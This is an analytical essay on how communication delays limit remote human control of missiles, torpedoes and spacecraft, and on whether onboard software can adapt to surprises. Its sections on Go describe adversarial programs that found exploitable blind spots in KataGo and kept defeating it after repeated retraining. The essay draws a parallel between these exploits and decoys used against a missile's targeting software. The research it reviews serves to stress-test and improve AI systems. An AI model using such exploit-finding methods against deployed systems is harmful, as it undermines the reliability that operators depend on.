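Both studies had nine drivers, with an average age of 22. The two papers report identical results for the older system, so the later one probably reused the earlier runs and doesn't independently confirm those results.

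The benefit shrinks at longer delays because the software has to predict further ahead. In the 2023 study, it correctly predicted whether the driver would turn left, turn right or go straight about 95% of the time one second ahead, but 88% of the time three seconds ahead. The driver was cooperative and the road was marked. These results are not good evidence that the method would work with a 20-second delay.

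The operator can also send the machine a series of positions to reach instead of steering commands. In Prakash and colleagues' simulations, a car that received positions stayed on course through tight corners, slippery patches and strong crosswinds, and delays of 250 to 350 milliseconds made almost no difference. But the drivers were computer models that knew the whole route in advance. An operator who knows the route can send positions early, whereas a missile controller may not know where the target will go.

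### What carries over to a missile

A missile, however, can't stop, and some researchers have prevented their operators from stopping too. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, people traced a path with a robot arm at delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in the early trials, so the experimenters imposed a pace and a time limit. Zhang and colleagues rejected any run with an average speed below 18 km/h, and discarded one driver's results for that reason. These experiments are closer to a missile attack than Ferrell's are, because the operators couldn't slow down as much as they liked to cope with the delay.

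In space, though, a missile may not need to stop while its controllers wait, because with its engine off it coasts along a path they can calculate. They can order a change of course, wait 20 seconds for the report and then order a smaller one. Moving and waiting should therefore work for much of a long flight against a target that coasts or holds a steady course. But if the target dodges and can shift by 4.4 km in each 30-second loop, the controllers may have a new error of that size every time they finish correcting the last one.

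A predictive display has the same weakness. It can use the controllers' orders to show where their own missile is, but it can't show what the enemy has decided in the meantime, and the enemy has good reason to do something the computer doesn't predict. Supervisory control is better suited to missiles, because a missile that tracks the target with its own sensors doesn't have to wait for the controllers' next order. But it still has to track the right object, and none of these studies involved decoys.

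Black's completion times also leave out failed attempts. When a student made a serious error, such as a move that disarranged the task, Black stopped the trial and had the student repeat it later. A controller can't repeat an attempt once the missile has passed the target, so a fair test for weapons would count the failures as well.

These experiments also didn't require anyone to decide what an object was, so they don't test the judgements that a delay should harm least.

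## Tests of whether automatic systems adapt to the unexpected

Inside the no-correction distance, a missile can respond to the enemy only with its own software. Those who defended crews in the 2011 thread assumed that only people can improvise, so software would fail there. Since then, researchers have tested software in fast combat, against opponents who search for its weaknesses, and on problems that were new to it. No test has combined all three conditions, as a new decoy in the last seconds of an attack would.

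### A dogfight in a simulator

On 20 August 2020, a program by Heron Systems, a small American defence contractor, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated air combat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, the pilot, call sign "Banger", had recently graduated from the US Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland.

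Eight teams entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Host explains in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that their programs first flew against five opponents that a laboratory had written. Against other programs, Heron's scored 213 kills and lost its own aircraft 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It won by attacking very aggressively. The human pilot, Banger, had watched the earlier rounds and prepared evasive manoeuvres, which kept him alive longer, but he never fired a shot.

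Five rounds are too few to show how much better the program was, since a pilot with a 45% chance of winning each round would still lose all five about one time in twenty. But Banger had no delay at the controls and had studied his opponent, and he still lost despite trying to evade. A pilot who saw the fight 10 seconds late would be unlikely to have done better.

The simulation left out the other countermeasures. C4ISRNET reported that the program had perfect information, so it did not have to deal with noise, jammers or decoys. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". Fortune also attributed part of the victory to the program's more accurate aim, which has little to do with adapting.

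### An opponent that searches for a weakness

The board game Go better illustrates what happens when an enemy studies an automatic system. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player who surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and programmers measure the amount of searching in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

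Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could run a copy of KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its replies, but could not inspect the network's internal values. It practised against a fixed version of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing to KataGo, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

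Another attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the stones. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, but otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

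People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He beat Leela Zero, another strong program, as well. The computer attacker, which had trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, so Pelrine's understanding of the trick seems to have transferred better to a different program.

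### Whether retraining repaired it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the ring. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

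In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried harder to repair the fault. They tested versions of KataGo that had more of this special training. They also trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated the process for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat almost every attack it had already met, but new attackers still defeated it.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
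|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no repair | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more again | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
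| After nine rounds of attack and repair | New ring from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the defence. Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-level Go program on a different kind of neural network, and the ring tactic beat it too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that practises against a copy of itself seldom meets a situation that both misjudge.

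People find the different rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo saw many examples in training and still did not reliably recognise new ones. The defenders of crews meant something like this when they said that machines can't improvise, and the experiments support them on this point.

### Why the ring resembles a decoy

A ship can defeat a missile without outflying it by releasing a decoy that the missile's software misjudges, and the software's confidence estimate may stay high until the decoy has succeeded. The Go attackers won in the same way, and a new version of the attack followed each repair. AlphaDogfight did not test this kind of deception, because Banger could manoeuvre but could not feed the program false information.

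In some respects a missile has a harder task than KataGo, because its sensors are noisy and the enemy may combine several countermeasures. KataGo had error-free information about the whole board, and its opponent could only place a stone or pass.

An enemy trying to fool a missile also has a harder task than the Go attackers did. They could consult a copy of their victim as often as they liked, while a navy may never capture the missile it faces and may see it in action only a few times. The low scores against Leela Zero suggest that attackers do much worse without a copy of the system they face. Capturing a missile would help, but any trick the navy found would still have to work as a physical decoy.

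Longer searches helped KataGo, but not enough. At 10 million visits, it took over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, it could make fewer than 56,000 visits in 20 seconds. With slightly more visits than that, the repaired versions still lost about half their games to the strongest ring attacks.

An amateur watching KataGo's game could have pointed out the ring many moves before the capture. A person light-seconds from a missile could likewise help if a deception took several minutes to develop. But at ten light-seconds, a warning about a decoy released 15 seconds before impact would arrive too late, because the signals would take 20 seconds to reach the person and return.

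### Puzzles without instructions

The Go programs had practised their game millions of times, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests systems on games they have not seen before. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, up to five keys, an undo key and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. It is not told the rules or even the goal, and has to work them out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

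The foundation describes every game as solvable by people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed all its levels on first contact. In many games, six or more did so. People in general can therefore solve these games, but a particular person on a missile crew might not.

The scoring penalises wasted moves. The score for each level is the number of moves a good human player needed, divided by the number the machine needed, and then squared. A machine that takes twice as many moves scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. At release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's April figures. In five-level games, a model could get that score by completing only the easy first level of each game and taking between three and four times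 as many moves as a person.

Some of the early failures came from poor organisation. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program with no prior training that kept a map of every situation it had reached and systematically explored untried actions. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview of the test, far more than the language models of the time. Systematic trial and error works when mistakes do little harm, but a missile cannot undo its mistakes.

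Forgetting was another cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it kept its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% when it could also use OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning. In a run with that system, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

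Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that such scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. That criticism matters when comparing companies, and 62.7% is the fairer figure for that purpose. But the additional features ARC Prize lists concern memory, and none of them gives hints about the games. Even at the setting with no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% with those features, compared with 35.2% on the standard set-up.

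These results refute the claim that only people can work out an unfamiliar situation, but they don't show that a machine can do so while someone is trying to mislead it. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals. Some contain guards or patrols, but these follow the game's rules and don't learn how the player behaves. The games also pause until the player moves. ARC Prize chose this format to test reasoning instead of reflexes, so a model can take any amount of time before it acts, whereas a missile keeps moving towards its target.

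### Battle staff and simulated spacecraft

The US Air Force's DASH experiments test whether AI can help battle managers, who decide which aircraft or weapons should deal with which threats. Officials believed that software helped the managers make faster and better decisions in the first experiment, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). In the second, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams working without it, according to a later article by Henley (2025).

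Both articles come from the public affairs office of an Air Force unit, and the figures from the second experiment are initial results. A count of options doesn't show how many of them would have worked. After the third experiment, in September 2025, a U.S. Air Force article claimed that exploring many plans at once lets operators adapt faster to unforeseen challenges. That is plausible if the list contains a good answer to the surprise, but somebody still has to find it. Checking thirty times as many options takes longer, and a hurried commander may accept the first.

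Such software helps distant controllers mainly by shortening the human part of the loop time. Suppose it cuts the time needed for a decision from five minutes to 30 seconds. At a distance of ten light-seconds, the loop time falls from 320 seconds to 50, which gives people far more chances to intervene in a 25-minute flight.

Other researchers have given the controls to the software. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to steer satellites in a commercial space-flight game. They built it for a competition about encounters with spacecraft that don't cooperate. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory created the competition, and *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (2024) thanks the team for its support. *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the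 Space Domain* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images.

The spacecraft contest is closer to controlling warships and missiles than a coloured grid is, but it is a weaker test of adaptation. Entrants knew what kind of encounter to prepare for, and Carrasco and colleagues also trained models for the task. An uncooperative spacecraft may flee without ever pretending to be something else. In the simulated chases of Eddy and colleagues, the two sides' propellant usually mattered more than the choice of control software, so even a clever pilot might make little difference.

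### The forecast for 2031

One participant expected that by 2031 AI would cope alone with anything likely to happen within a 20-second delay. That date is more than four years away, but part of the forecast already looks sound. Software could outfly a good pilot in 2020, at least with perfect information, and by 2026 it could learn the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Its score on those games had been almost zero about six months earlier, so AI could improve a great deal by 2031.

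However, Astra is a large model that runs in a data centre. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per game for a human tester. A missile that had to consult such a model from ten light-seconds away would face the same delay and jamming as one that depended on a human crew. A ship could carry the computers closer to the battle without life support, but during the last seconds of an attack the missile would have to rely on its onboard software.

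Simple target tracking already runs aboard combat drones. Working out an unfamiliar trick is much more demanding, and there is still little evidence that small models can do it. ARC Prize awarded the June 2026 prize in its contest for open-source programs to Tufa Labs, whose entry uses a small open language model that writes and runs its own code to play the contest's games. The final results are due on 4 December 2026. Even a high score would not show that the model could run on a missile's computer, or finish writing and running its code before the missile reached the target.

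The hardest part of the forecast is the phrase "anything likely to happen". Engineers can estimate how often a sensor will fail and test the software for it. But an enemy chooses a trick because the software handles it badly, so a mistake that almost never occurs in ordinary tests may occur in every battle. The ring almost never appeared in KataGo's ordinary games, but once somebody searched for a weakness, it beat KataGo in nearly every game. A general model like Astra might recognise a trick that a specialised Go program misses, but its puzzle scores don't show whether it would, because nobody designed the puzzles to exploit its weaknesses.

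By 2031, software will probably cope alone with faults, dodging targets and variations on familiar decoys. It probably won't cope with everything an enemy who has studied the missile can do in 20 seconds. A wrong forecast would not prove those who favour human crews right, because if people can't respond within those 20 seconds, the only alternative to imperfect software is no response.

The case for involving people is stronger between attacks and between software versions than during an attack. In the Go experiments, a program found the ring attack, a person learned to use it against other programs, and KataGo's developers then trained KataGo to resist it. A missile's designers could attack their own software in the same way before an enemy does. They should expect to repeat the work, because even after nine rounds of repairs, a new attacker won again with less than a twentieth of the defenders'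 computing.

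## Spacecraft controlled from light-seconds and light-minutes away

Space agencies have dealt with real surprises despite real communication delays, which neither the laboratory studies nor the software tests required. The records of Apollo 13, DART and Hayabusa2 show who worked out what to do when something went wrong, where they were and how long they took. None of the three missions faced an enemy, but any of them could have lost its spacecraft through a mistake, and a mistake on Apollo 13 could also have killed the crew.

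### Apollo 13

Much of the improvising during Apollo 13 took place in Houston, a little over a light-second from the spacecraft, though a commenter in the thread that dikarel started offered the mission as proof that people on board can improvise.

In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon, and the three astronauts took refuge in the lunar module, the small craft built for the landing. It carried too little lithium hydroxide, the chemical that removes carbon dioxide from the air, for three people over at least four days. The command module, the main cabin, had plenty, but its square canisters did not fit the lunar module's system. NASA's *Apollo 13 Lunar Surface* describes how staff in Houston looked for a way to use them with only materials in the two cabins, and credits the engineer Ed Smylie with the resulting adapter.

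Engineers tested the adapter on the ground while the flight continued. NASA's *Apollo 13 LiOH Canister Test* reports that the engineers sent the details to the crew once it appeared that the adapter would work, and that the adapter cut the carbon dioxide in the cabin from 15 millimetres of mercury to 0.2. The test also showed how often the crew should change the canisters. According to NASA's *Apollo 13 LiOH canister breakthrough test*, this saved electricity because the spacecraft no longer had to transmit measurements for that purpose.

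The astronauts had to build the device. About 89 hours into the flight, Mission Control suggested that they start and guessed that the work would take "four sets of hands", according to NASA's *Apollo Flight Journal*. Houston could not send pictures, so it had to describe everything in words, as Space Center Houston's *Apollo 13 infographic* explains. In the transcript on Spacelog, Joe Kerwin in Houston dictates the steps to the astronaut Jack Swigert and asks him to speak up because the link from the spacecraft is noisy.

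People on the ground also helped the crew fly the spacecraft. The crew could steer by hand throughout, but took about an hour and a half after the explosion to restore full automatic control of the spacecraft's orientation. During that time, Mission Control told them which switches and circuit breakers to use. Gizmodo Australia reports that controllers later read the crew a procedure for a slow roll to control the spacecraft's temperature, and that problems steadying the roll lasted more than an hour.

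So Apollo 13 is weak evidence that a crew can solve a problem alone. The people who designed the adapter were in Houston, with a laboratory and no need to ration power, and the delay of a few seconds hardly affected them. At ten light-seconds, each exchange would have taken about 17 seconds longer, which would have made dictating the instructions tedious but not impossible. The astronauts were still essential because someone aboard had to build the adapter, although an uncrewed spacecraft would not have needed clean air.

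A critic in the thread replied that the triumph of Apollo 13 was "simply not dying", since the crew never landed on the Moon. The critic argued that people far from any resources have few options, and that a warship's crew whose plan had failed could do little more than choose another target. The critic underrates the help a crew can get by radio, although an enemy might jam the radio.

### DART finds its target

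On 26 September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos to see whether the collision would change the asteroid's orbit. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. DART hit it at 6.1 km/s, about 11 million km from Earth. Gizmodo's *What if DART misses the asteroid* gives the one-way signal delay as 38 seconds.

DART is the mission in this section most like a missile attack. Rehm notes in *SMART Nav* that the equations for hitting an asteroid look much like those for hitting a missile, and Foust reports in *Applied planetary science* that DART's navigation software drew on missile-defence technology.

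The first serious surprise came while people on Earth were still steering, when the spacecraft began to drift off course after a correction 19 days before impact (Bellerose, Bhaskaran and colleagues, 2023, *Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART)*). The drift probably came from misaligned thrusters, which the spacecraft fired often to keep its camera and antenna pointed accurately. Over several days, engineers devised a change to the thruster-control software and had it reviewed. They needed a few tries to get it past the spacecraft's own safeguards. By 17 September, nine days before impact, the drift had fallen to about a tenth of its earlier level.

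The team then corrected an error of about 135 km and cancelled a series of scientific observations that would have required more thruster firing. The last correction from Earth came a day before impact. By then DART was so well aimed at Didymos that the automatic system, SMART Nav, had little to do for its first three hours.

*Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) reports that SMART Nav took control of the spacecraft four hours and five minutes before impact. The camera could not yet distinguish the two asteroids, so the software aimed for Didymos, the larger one, until it could reliably detect Dimorphos. It first detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and began steering towards it 23 minutes later.

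About once a second, the software searched the latest picture for patches of light, calculated the centre of each and selected the smaller of the two asteroids. It then predicted where that asteroid would be and decided whether a manoeuvre was worth the propellant. The processor was about as powerful as the one in the original PlayStation, a 1990s games console.

In early simulations DART often missed Dimorphos, for many reasons. Rehm reports that the camera's orientation could make the spacecraft point in exactly the wrong direction, and that a shadow across Didymos could make it look like two objects, leading the software to choose the wrong one. The team also prepared for an undiscovered third asteroid. They tried targets shaped like dog bones, squashed potatoes and rubber ducks, and ran between 10,000 and 20,000 simulations of the last four hours. Chen, Jensenius and Ericksen (2023),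 in *NASA's DART SMART Nav*, add that engineers updated the simulation after each in-flight test and adjusted the software's settings where necessary.

*NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav*, by Chen, Jensenius and colleagues, shows that shadows did produce extra objects in the last minutes of the real approach, but by then the software was considering only objects near the predicted position of Dimorphos. DART hit 1.7 metres from the centre of the sunlit part that its camera could see, and about 25 metres from the centre of the whole asteroid. Filtering objects by position might not reject a decoy, because a ship releases its decoys from where the missile's software predicts the ship will be.

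### What DART's controllers could still do

The delay alone did not rule out controlling DART from Earth, although Rehm gives it as the reason for automation because a round trip took over a minute, in which DART covered more than 300 km. With ten seconds for a decision, the loop from image to correction would have taken 86 seconds, so only images taken in about the last 530 km would have been too late to act on. DART had already stopped manoeuvring by then, 2.5 minutes before impact and more than 900 km out, so that its last pictures would be sharp.

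Bellerose and colleagues give a better reason. Teams on the ground usually need a few hours to work out a spacecraft's position, but Dimorphos became visible little more than an hour before impact. The main obstacle in this case was the time taken by the human part of the control loop.

Controllers could still have intervened. SpaceNews reports that they had prepared 21 contingency plans, such as adjusting the camera if Dimorphos was too dim or telling the spacecraft to change targets. They used none of these plans, and one of the engineers said no adjustments were needed in the final four hours, according to *'Terror and joy'*. The mission therefore doesn't show how well a late intervention would have worked.

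Accounts differ on how late the team could still intervene. Rehm, writing before the launch, says the team could take back control until the last half hour. SpaceNews says they could send commands until the final minutes. Both may be right about different orders, because DART needed a long time to change course but almost no time to change a camera setting once the signal arrived.

DART could accelerate at only about one ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. The mass of the two asteroids and their 12-hour orbit imply that they were about 1.2 km apart. If DART had been heading for the wrong one, it might have needed about 26 minutes of continuous thrust to reach the other. Adding the round-trip signal time and some time for a decision gives a deadline close to Rehm's half hour. The signals would account for little more than a minute of that. Controllers of a missile that can turn hard could decide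 much later.

If DART had missed, it could not have turned round. The team had prepared to use the spacecraft's experimental ion engine for a second attempt about two and a half years later.

### Hayabusa2 finds nowhere to land

Hayabusa2, a Japanese spacecraft, reached the asteroid Ryugu in June 2018 to collect material from its surface. Associated Press (2018) gave the distance from Earth as 280 million km, so a signal took more than 15 minutes each way.

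Under the original plan, Hayabusa2 could aim to within only about 50 metres, so it needed a flat area about 100 metres wide. The mission's engineers had expected to find areas that size, but according to *The touchdown site* (2019), published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, they couldn't find one even 30 metres wide.

JAXA postponed the landing, planned for late October, and used the time to practise. On 25 October, Hayabusa2 descended and dropped a target marker, an object its camera could recognise, close to the intended site. The rehearsal showed that the spacecraft could navigate to within about 15 metres, much better than expected, but landing with that accuracy still required a flat area 30 metres wide.

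The solution, described in *The science from asteroid sample return missions* (2026), was for Hayabusa2 to find a marker already on the ground and move to a chosen position beside it. The original Hayabusa had dropped a marker during its landing and followed it down, so its accuracy depended on where the marker fell. JAXA had planned the new method, called "pinpoint touchdown", for a later landing near an artificial crater. The method reduced the maximum error to 2.7 metres, just small enough to land in a clear circle six metres across.

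The engineers also had to map the boulders, improve their model of the asteroid's gravity and have the spacecraft land with its tail raised to clear the rocks. They had originally wanted no boulder higher than 50 centimetres, but later accepted heights of up to 70.

The landing took place on 22 February 2019, about four months late. Redesign accounted for only part of the delay. Davis (2018), in *Collecting a sample from asteroid Ryugu is going to be dicey*, reports that Ryugu was about to pass behind the Sun, which would interrupt communication for roughly a month.

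On the day before the landing, as controllers prepared to start the descent, they noticed that the spacecraft's position as calculated on board differed from their own estimate. JAXA's *Asteroid explorer, Hayabusa2, reporter briefing* (2019) attributes the problem to a slight difference in the timing of the guidance program. The controllers prepared and checked a new plan in about five hours, and sped up the descent to keep to the scheduled landing time. They had practised both a late start and a faster descent.

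Hayabusa2 was hovering 8.5 metres above the surface at 07:26 Japanese time and touched down at 07:29. Nobody on Earth could help during the final descent, because the signals it sent while hovering arrived more than ten minutes after it had landed. The spacecraft landed about a metre from the centre of the circle.

The spacecraft monitored its own descent and would have climbed away automatically if anything looked wrong. JAXA set strict conditions for continuing because it had reserved time for another attempt. After the landing, engineers found that some of the optical sensors were receiving less light than before. They decided a second landing would need careful preparation, and carried out the crater experiment first. The second landing was accurate to about 60 centimetres.

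### Rovers on Mars

Mars is between about 3 and 22 light-minutes from Earth, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. Someone driving a Mars rover from Earth would see a rock in its path minutes after the rover had hit it.

*More than machines*, an essay in The Space Review, says the rovers now make thousands of decisions without human input, including how to cross the ground and which places deserve a closer look. Controllers who once debated every decision now "increasingly monitor rather than direct". The essay mainly argues for sending people into space and doesn't say how far rovers drive by themselves or how often they need help, so it is better evidence that rovers do more of the work than of how much more they do.

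A rover can also stop if its software can't find a safe route, and wait while people on Earth study the pictures and send a new plan. This is the "move-and-wait" method from the laboratory, with pauses of minutes or hours instead of seconds. DART could not stop, and Hayabusa2 could stop only before its final descent.

### Who adapted, and how quickly

| Surprise | Signal delay, one way | Who found the answer | Time taken |
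|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 13 lacks usable canisters | A little over 1 s | Engineers in Houston | Hours |
| DART drifts off course | Under a minute | Engineers on Earth | Several days |
| DART must find an asteroid nobody has seen up close | 38 s | Onboard software, after years of testing on Earth | 23 min from first detection to first turn towards it |
| Hayabusa2 finds no flat ground | More than 15 min | Engineers on Earth | About 4 months, including the radio blackout |
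| Hayabusa2 has the wrong position before its descent | More than 15 min | Controllers on Earth | About 5 hours |
| Hayabusa2 must hit a 6-metre circle | More than 15 min | Onboard software, after redesign on Earth | Minutes |

People far from a spacecraft could adapt its behaviour during an attempt when the problem left them more time than they needed to solve it. DART had only one attempt, and engineers changed its software in the middle of it, since its drift left them more than a week to do so. Hayabusa2's controllers also changed its descent after the landing operation had begun. Otherwise, the landings on Ryugu fit well with the simpler rule that distant people adapt between attempts and onboard systems adapt within one.

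The controllers of these spacecraft took much longer to respond than the ten seconds assumed for a missile's controllers. Hayabusa2's controllers needed five hours even for a fault they had rehearsed, 12 times the length of the 25-minute missile flight in the ten-light-second example. A military crew would accept more risk and skip some of the checks, but ten seconds still seems realistic only for choosing between prepared responses, as DART's controllers could have done with their 21 contingencies. Inventing a response takes so much longer that halving the distance would barely shorten the total response time.

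The onboard systems also adapted less than their success suggests. SMART Nav's designers knew that the shape of Dimorphos was uncertain, so they tested the software with many shapes. Hayabusa2 was programmed to back away if a situation fell outside its limits. In both cases, the software dealt with unknown details of a problem that people had already described. When the problem was new, as with the missing flat ground, people had to rethink the plan.

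All these people had the advantage of not facing an enemy. JAXA could spend four months finding a better method because the chosen site on Ryugu did not become more hazardous in the meantime. Dimorphos followed an orbit that astronomers could predict. A target accelerating at one thousandth of Earth's gravity from the moment DART first detected it would have been about 94 km from its predicted position by the planned impact, and DART could have shifted its own path by about 9 km at most.

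Aborting automatically would also be riskier in a war. Hayabusa2 could safely climb away whenever its readings looked wrong, because no enemy was trying to distort them. If a missile followed the same rule, an enemy who learned what triggered it could defeat the missile by causing it to abort, without having to make it misidentify the ship.

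## Torpedoes, missiles and aircraft steered by a distant operator

Spacecraft controllers have coped with long delays, but never with an enemy. Crews who steer torpedoes, bombs and drones after launch do face enemies, but their orders usually arrive almost at once. If these crews can't prevent a mistake in the last seconds of an attack, an operator light-seconds away is no more likely to prevent one.

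### Why navies keep a wire to the torpedo

Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so submarines control many of their torpedoes through a wire. The Tides of History (2024), a history blog, describes how the American Mark 48 unwinds wire from a dispenser in the launch tube and can carry a second dispenser at its tail. According to the U.S. Navy, the submarine uses the wire to send updated estimates of the target's movements, and the torpedo sends data back.

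The crew's main advantage is the submarine's sonar, which is more sensitive than the torpedo's. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an operator with access to it can help the torpedo avoid decoys and jammers. The crew may also have listened to a ship for some time before firing, so they might notice a new source of noise beside it. For the final attack, the torpedo no longer has the wire and homes by itself.

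If a Mark 48 torpedo misses, the crew can send it a new plan, and the same torpedo can attack again within minutes. DART would have needed more than two years for a second attempt.

NavWeaps, a website on the history of naval weapons, describes a wire-guided version of the American Mark 37 torpedo, in service from 1960, that could receive corrections if its target manoeuvred after launch. It was longer, slower and heavier than the version before it, but more effective against agile submarines. The US Navy evidently accepted a slower torpedo in order to be able to correct its course.

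Since then torpedoes have become better at working alone. The Mark 48 switches to fully autonomous homing if it loses its wire, according to Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025). In Royal Navy trials, the submarine *Audacious* fired five improved Spearfish torpedoes to test their homing against countermeasures (Royal Navy, 2021). Yet the same upgrade includes a new fibre-optic link to the submarine, which the Royal Navy (2024) expects to improve accuracy. Britain plans to keep the weapon until 2060, according to Janes' *UK declares IOC for Spearfish Mod 1 heavyweight torpedo*. A wider Janes survey lists both faster wire links and homing software that can tell targets from decoys, so navies seem to regard the two as complementary. Armies have also adopted cable links for small drones.

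### Slow sound and old news

Torpedo crews also face a delay, because sound travels through seawater at only about 1,500 metres a second. Sound from a ship 8.7 km away takes 5.8 seconds to reach a submarine. Light would travel 1.7 million km in that time. But the crew's order reaches the torpedo by wire in a tiny fraction of a second.

If the human part takes ten seconds, the loop time is 15.8 seconds. A torpedo running at 35 knots (18 metres a second) covers about 285 metres in that time, or 3% of its eight-minute run to a stationary ship. The share was 2% in the example of a missile controlled from ten light-seconds away. A torpedo crew is therefore in much the same position as the controllers of that imaginary missile, except that its target is far less agile. In the other 5.8 seconds of the loop, a ship at 25 knots moves only about 75 metres, less than the length of a frigate.

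The crew's analysis probably takes more time than the sound takes to reach the submarine. Listening gives a ship's direction but not its distance, so the crew has to work out distance, course and speed from how the direction changes. That can take minutes, and the crew has to revise its estimates if the ship turns. According to Janes, the fibre-optic link in the new Spearfish torpedo reduces the delay in sending data, but this won't help much because the sound still has to reach the submarine and the crew still has to analyse it.

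The crew steers the torpedo close to the right ship, and the torpedo then guides itself, because near the target its sonar provides more current information than the crew has. The improved Mark 37 could detect a target with its own sonar at about 1,000 yards, a distance sound travels in 0.6 seconds. It could therefore take over well before the last few hundred metres, where the crew could no longer help.

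### The *San Luis* loses its wires

This arrangement failed in the 1982 Falklands War, when the Argentine submarine *San Luis* attacked British warships without sinking any. *¿Listas para el combate?* ("Ready for combat?"; Sciaroni, 2014) gives the most detailed account.

The *San Luis* left port on 11 April with ten German SST-4 wire-guided anti-ship torpedoes and 14 self-guided Mark 37s. Eight days later the computer that controlled its torpedoes broke down, and nobody on board could repair it. The crew then had to calculate by hand and could guide only one torpedo at a time instead of three, according to The National Interest's *How the Falklands War Could Have Gone Very Differently*.

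On 1 May the crew fired an SST-4 torpedo at a frigate from about 9,500 yards (8.7 km, as in the example above). Two minutes later, with most of the run still ahead, they received a signal that the guidance wire had broken. They heard no explosion. British forces then hunted the submarine for 20 hours with depth charges and at least one torpedo, according to Harper, a US Navy officer who studied the war's submarine operations in 1994.

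On the night of 10–11 May the *San Luis* found two more frigates, *Alacrity* and *Arrow*, both towing decoys that made noise to attract torpedoes. The crew fired a torpedo at *Alacrity* from 5,600 yards and lost the guidance wire after two or three minutes. About six minutes after launch they heard a small metallic bang from the expected direction. *Arrow*'s crew later recovered its decoy and found it dented.

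Perhaps the torpedo continued on its own, homed in on the decoy and struck it without exploding. Harper quotes a description of the damage as "conclusive proof" that a British countermeasure had fooled the torpedo. Sciaroni treats it as speculation, which seems fairer, since the only evidence is a bang and some dents. If the torpedo did hit the decoy, that is the kind of mistake the wire was supposed to prevent.

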